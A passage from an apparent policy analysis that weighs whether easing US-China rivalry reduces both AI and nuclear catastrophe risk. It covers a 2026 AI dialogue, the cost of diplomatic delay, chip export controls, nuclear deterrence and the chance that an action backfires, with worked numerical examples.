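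Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and later in the same interview as covering any "major military operation". A warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the agreement only under the first description. The agreement seems to cover much more than the 2024 promise, but until the two governments explain its terms, neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

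It is too early to see any effect on either risk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts valued the new working-level contacts. Other disputes could disrupt the AI talks. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the talks began within trade negotiations and that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan.

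### How tractable and how neglected

Tse distinguishes broad actions, which promote peace and cooperation in general, from specific ones aimed at a single danger. He is most uncertain about tractability, meaning whether extra effort can make progress on a problem, and notes that dialogue may achieve little unless the two sides' interests already align. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of great-power war very difficult to reduce and thinks direct work on AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may do more good.

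A settlement between rivals is hard in large part because both governments have to consent and keep consenting. Alignment researchers don't need a foreign government's permission, and if they publish their results, developers in both countries can use them. A president can make launch procedures safer by giving an order. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with missiles already due for retirement, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later.

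Bush's decision was a separate action, but the end of the Cold War had made it much easier. Russia and the United States still keep many missiles ready to fire, so a government that can act alone may still not do so. Alignment research, by contrast, may not find a solution in time, or a company in a hurry may ignore the solution.

Preventing war is also less neglected than many other problems. 80,000 Hours says thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it, and Tse said in 2018 that the US government had tens of billions of dollars in its budget for nuclear security. But 80,000 Hours still wants more experts who understand both international politics and the risks from AI, and Tse cites a report that found that some of the largest gaps in nuclear policy are outside the United States.

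Extra people help only if a shortage of people is preventing progress. Another analyst will make little difference if two presidents don't want an agreement, but a workable draft could be very useful if they do. Such preparation may look useless for years before becoming valuable within weeks. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had been working together for more than six years, since October 2019, when their governments agreed to hold talks.

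None of this gives the cost of weakening rivalry by 1 per cent. The thresholds of 1.43 and 0.61 in the running example show only how much a shared-cause action has to achieve for the same money.

### What delay costs

Diplomacy is slow, and an action can prevent only the catastrophes that would happen after it takes effect. If a risk is spread evenly over *T* years and an action takes *D* years to work, the remaining share of its benefit is 1 − *D*/*T*.

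Suppose, for illustration, that the AI risk is spread over 10 years, the nuclear risk over 50, and diplomacy takes 4 years to end rivalry. Then 60 per cent of the AI benefit and 92 per cent of the nuclear benefit remain. In the running example, the reduction in AI risk shrinks from 0.030 to 0.018, and the reduction in nuclear risk from 0.027 to 0.025. If the loss can occur only once, other delays have these effects:

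| Years before rivalry ends | Fall in AI risk | Fall in nuclear risk | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| **2** | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| **4** | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| **8** | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| **10** | 0 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

A four-year delay removes about a quarter of the total benefit, and most of what remains comes from the lower nuclear risk. After ten years, acting on the shared causes reduces only nuclear risk. Four years may be optimistic. The United States first proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and it took about four years to agree on rules for ships, a far smaller task than ending a rivalry.

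The comparison with separate work depends on whether that work is also delayed. With no delays, removing 1 per cent of the shared cause is worth as much as removing 0.70 per cent of AI risk. The figure falls to 0.52 per cent if only the work on the shared cause takes four years to have an effect, but rises to 0.86 per cent if alignment research takes four years too. An equal delay reduces the value of alignment research more, because all of its benefit comes from lowering AI risk, which arrives sooner than nuclear risk.

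The even spread of risk is a simplifying assumption, and the actual timing may differ. If AI systems will not be dangerous for another five years, a four-year delay loses none of the AI benefit. If most of the danger comes in the next two years, diplomacy will come too late for nearly all of it. If AI risk is spread over 50 years, as nuclear risk is in the example, 92 per cent of both benefits remain.

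The benefit also depends on how long better relations last. If rivalry ended after four years and returned four years later, the AI benefit would be 40 per cent of its original size and the nuclear benefit only 8 per cent. Total risk would fall by 0.013 instead of 0.039. A brief improvement could therefore usefully reduce AI risk if it came at the right time, but reducing nuclear risk requires one that outlasts the leaders who arranged it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but that assurance does not cover the other four decades, when they will not be.

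### Chip export controls

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence.

Supporters can argue that the controls slow a rival without its consent and take effect quickly, so little of the benefit is lost to delay. A larger American lead could also leave more room for precautions, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the controls keep chips scarce, fewer projects will be able to build the most dangerous systems.

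One argument against chip export controls is that a Chinese government that believes AI will decide its security may treat the loss of chips as a threat to its survival. Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If it catches up, the United States will lose a source of leverage, and inspectors will find it harder to count chips for a treaty. The controls could also weaken a reason for peace, because China has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy the chips they make.

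Events in 2026 don't settle the argument. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts named new American chip restrictions among the things that could test improved US-China relations. Yet Trump and Xi met three times that year and agreed on the AI dialogue while controls were in force. The controls evidently don't prevent talks, but the two governments might have agreed on more without them.

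In the running example, a small increase in hostility would cancel the benefit of export controls. Suppose the controls cut AI risk by a tenth whatever the state of rivalry. If they had no other effect, they would lower total risk by 0.0075. That gain would disappear if they also raised the probability of intense rivalry from 30 to 34.5 per cent. Someone who supports the controls therefore has to believe that they slow China down and that this reduces AI risk by more than the added hostility raises total risk.

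### Stronger nuclear deterrence

A stronger deterrent could reduce AI risk by making it less dangerous to come second. If a country could still retaliate against a rival with superintelligence, it would have less reason to rush. In the worked race, enmity *e* might fall from 0.6 to 0.2, which would make both sides careful and cut the chance of an AI disaster from 30 to 5 per cent. Weapons that could survive a surprise attack would also make a nuclear first strike less tempting.

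The strongest evidence against relying on stronger deterrence is the present arms race, in which China and the United States can each describe their own build-up that way. The effects can also spread to other countries. Tse notes that India developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. Leaders who feel safe from a nuclear attack may also take more risks in smaller conflicts, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

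Whether the hopeful argument holds depends largely on which weapons a government adds. Hard-to-find submarines would support it, but more accurate missiles and better defences would also make a first strike more effective.

The net effect could easily be close to zero. Suppose that, under intense rivalry, a stronger deterrent lowered AI risk from 15 to 12 per cent and raised nuclear risk from 10 to 13 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from 23.5 to 23.4 per cent. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a nuclear one would strongly favour the policy, while someone who thought AI risk was much smaller would oppose it.

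### When an action might do harm

An action that probably helps can still backfire. Talks might collapse in public and leave both sides more suspicious, or a hotline might encourage leaders to take risks because they expect to be able to talk their way out. If an action has a probability *w* of raising the chance of rivalry by as much as it was meant to lower it, its expected benefit is multiplied by 1 − 2*w*. A 10 per cent chance of backfiring therefore reduces the expected benefit by a fifth rather than a tenth, because an action that backfires does harm as well as failing to help.

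In the running example, an attempt to weaken rivalry by 1 per cent is worth as much as removing these percentages of each risk immediately and with no chance of backfiring:

| Chance that the attempt backfires | AI risk, no delay | Nuclear risk, no delay | AI risk, 4-year delay | Nuclear risk, 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.70% | 1.64% | 0.52% | 1.21% |
| **10%** | 0.56% | 1.31% | 0.41% | 0.97% |
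| **20%** | 0.42% | 0.98% | 0.31% | 0.72% |
| **50%** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ignoring cost, delay and side effects, removing 1 per cent of the shared cause is clearly better than removing 1 per cent of nuclear risk. A four-year delay combined with a 10 per cent chance of backfiring is enough to make removing nuclear risk the better choice. If backfiring would do three times as much harm as the intended benefit, a 25 per cent chance of it would reduce the expected benefit to zero.

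Separate actions can backfire too. Better alignment methods might make companies confident enough to build more powerful systems sooner, and slower launch procedures might make a government fear losing its missiles before it could use them. If a separate action has the same delays and chance of backfiring as the shared-cause action, that chance doesn't affect the comparison. It counts against diplomacy only if diplomacy is more likely to backfire, which is plausible because the result depends on how a rival interprets it.

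A government can also limit the harm by monitoring the results and adjusting its actions. If it stopped a backfiring action in time to prevent half of the harm, a 20 per cent chance of backfiring would leave 70 per cent of the benefit instead of 60. A government can leave a dialogue or rewrite the rules of an incident channel within weeks, but lifting export controls would not undo the chip industry that China had built in response.
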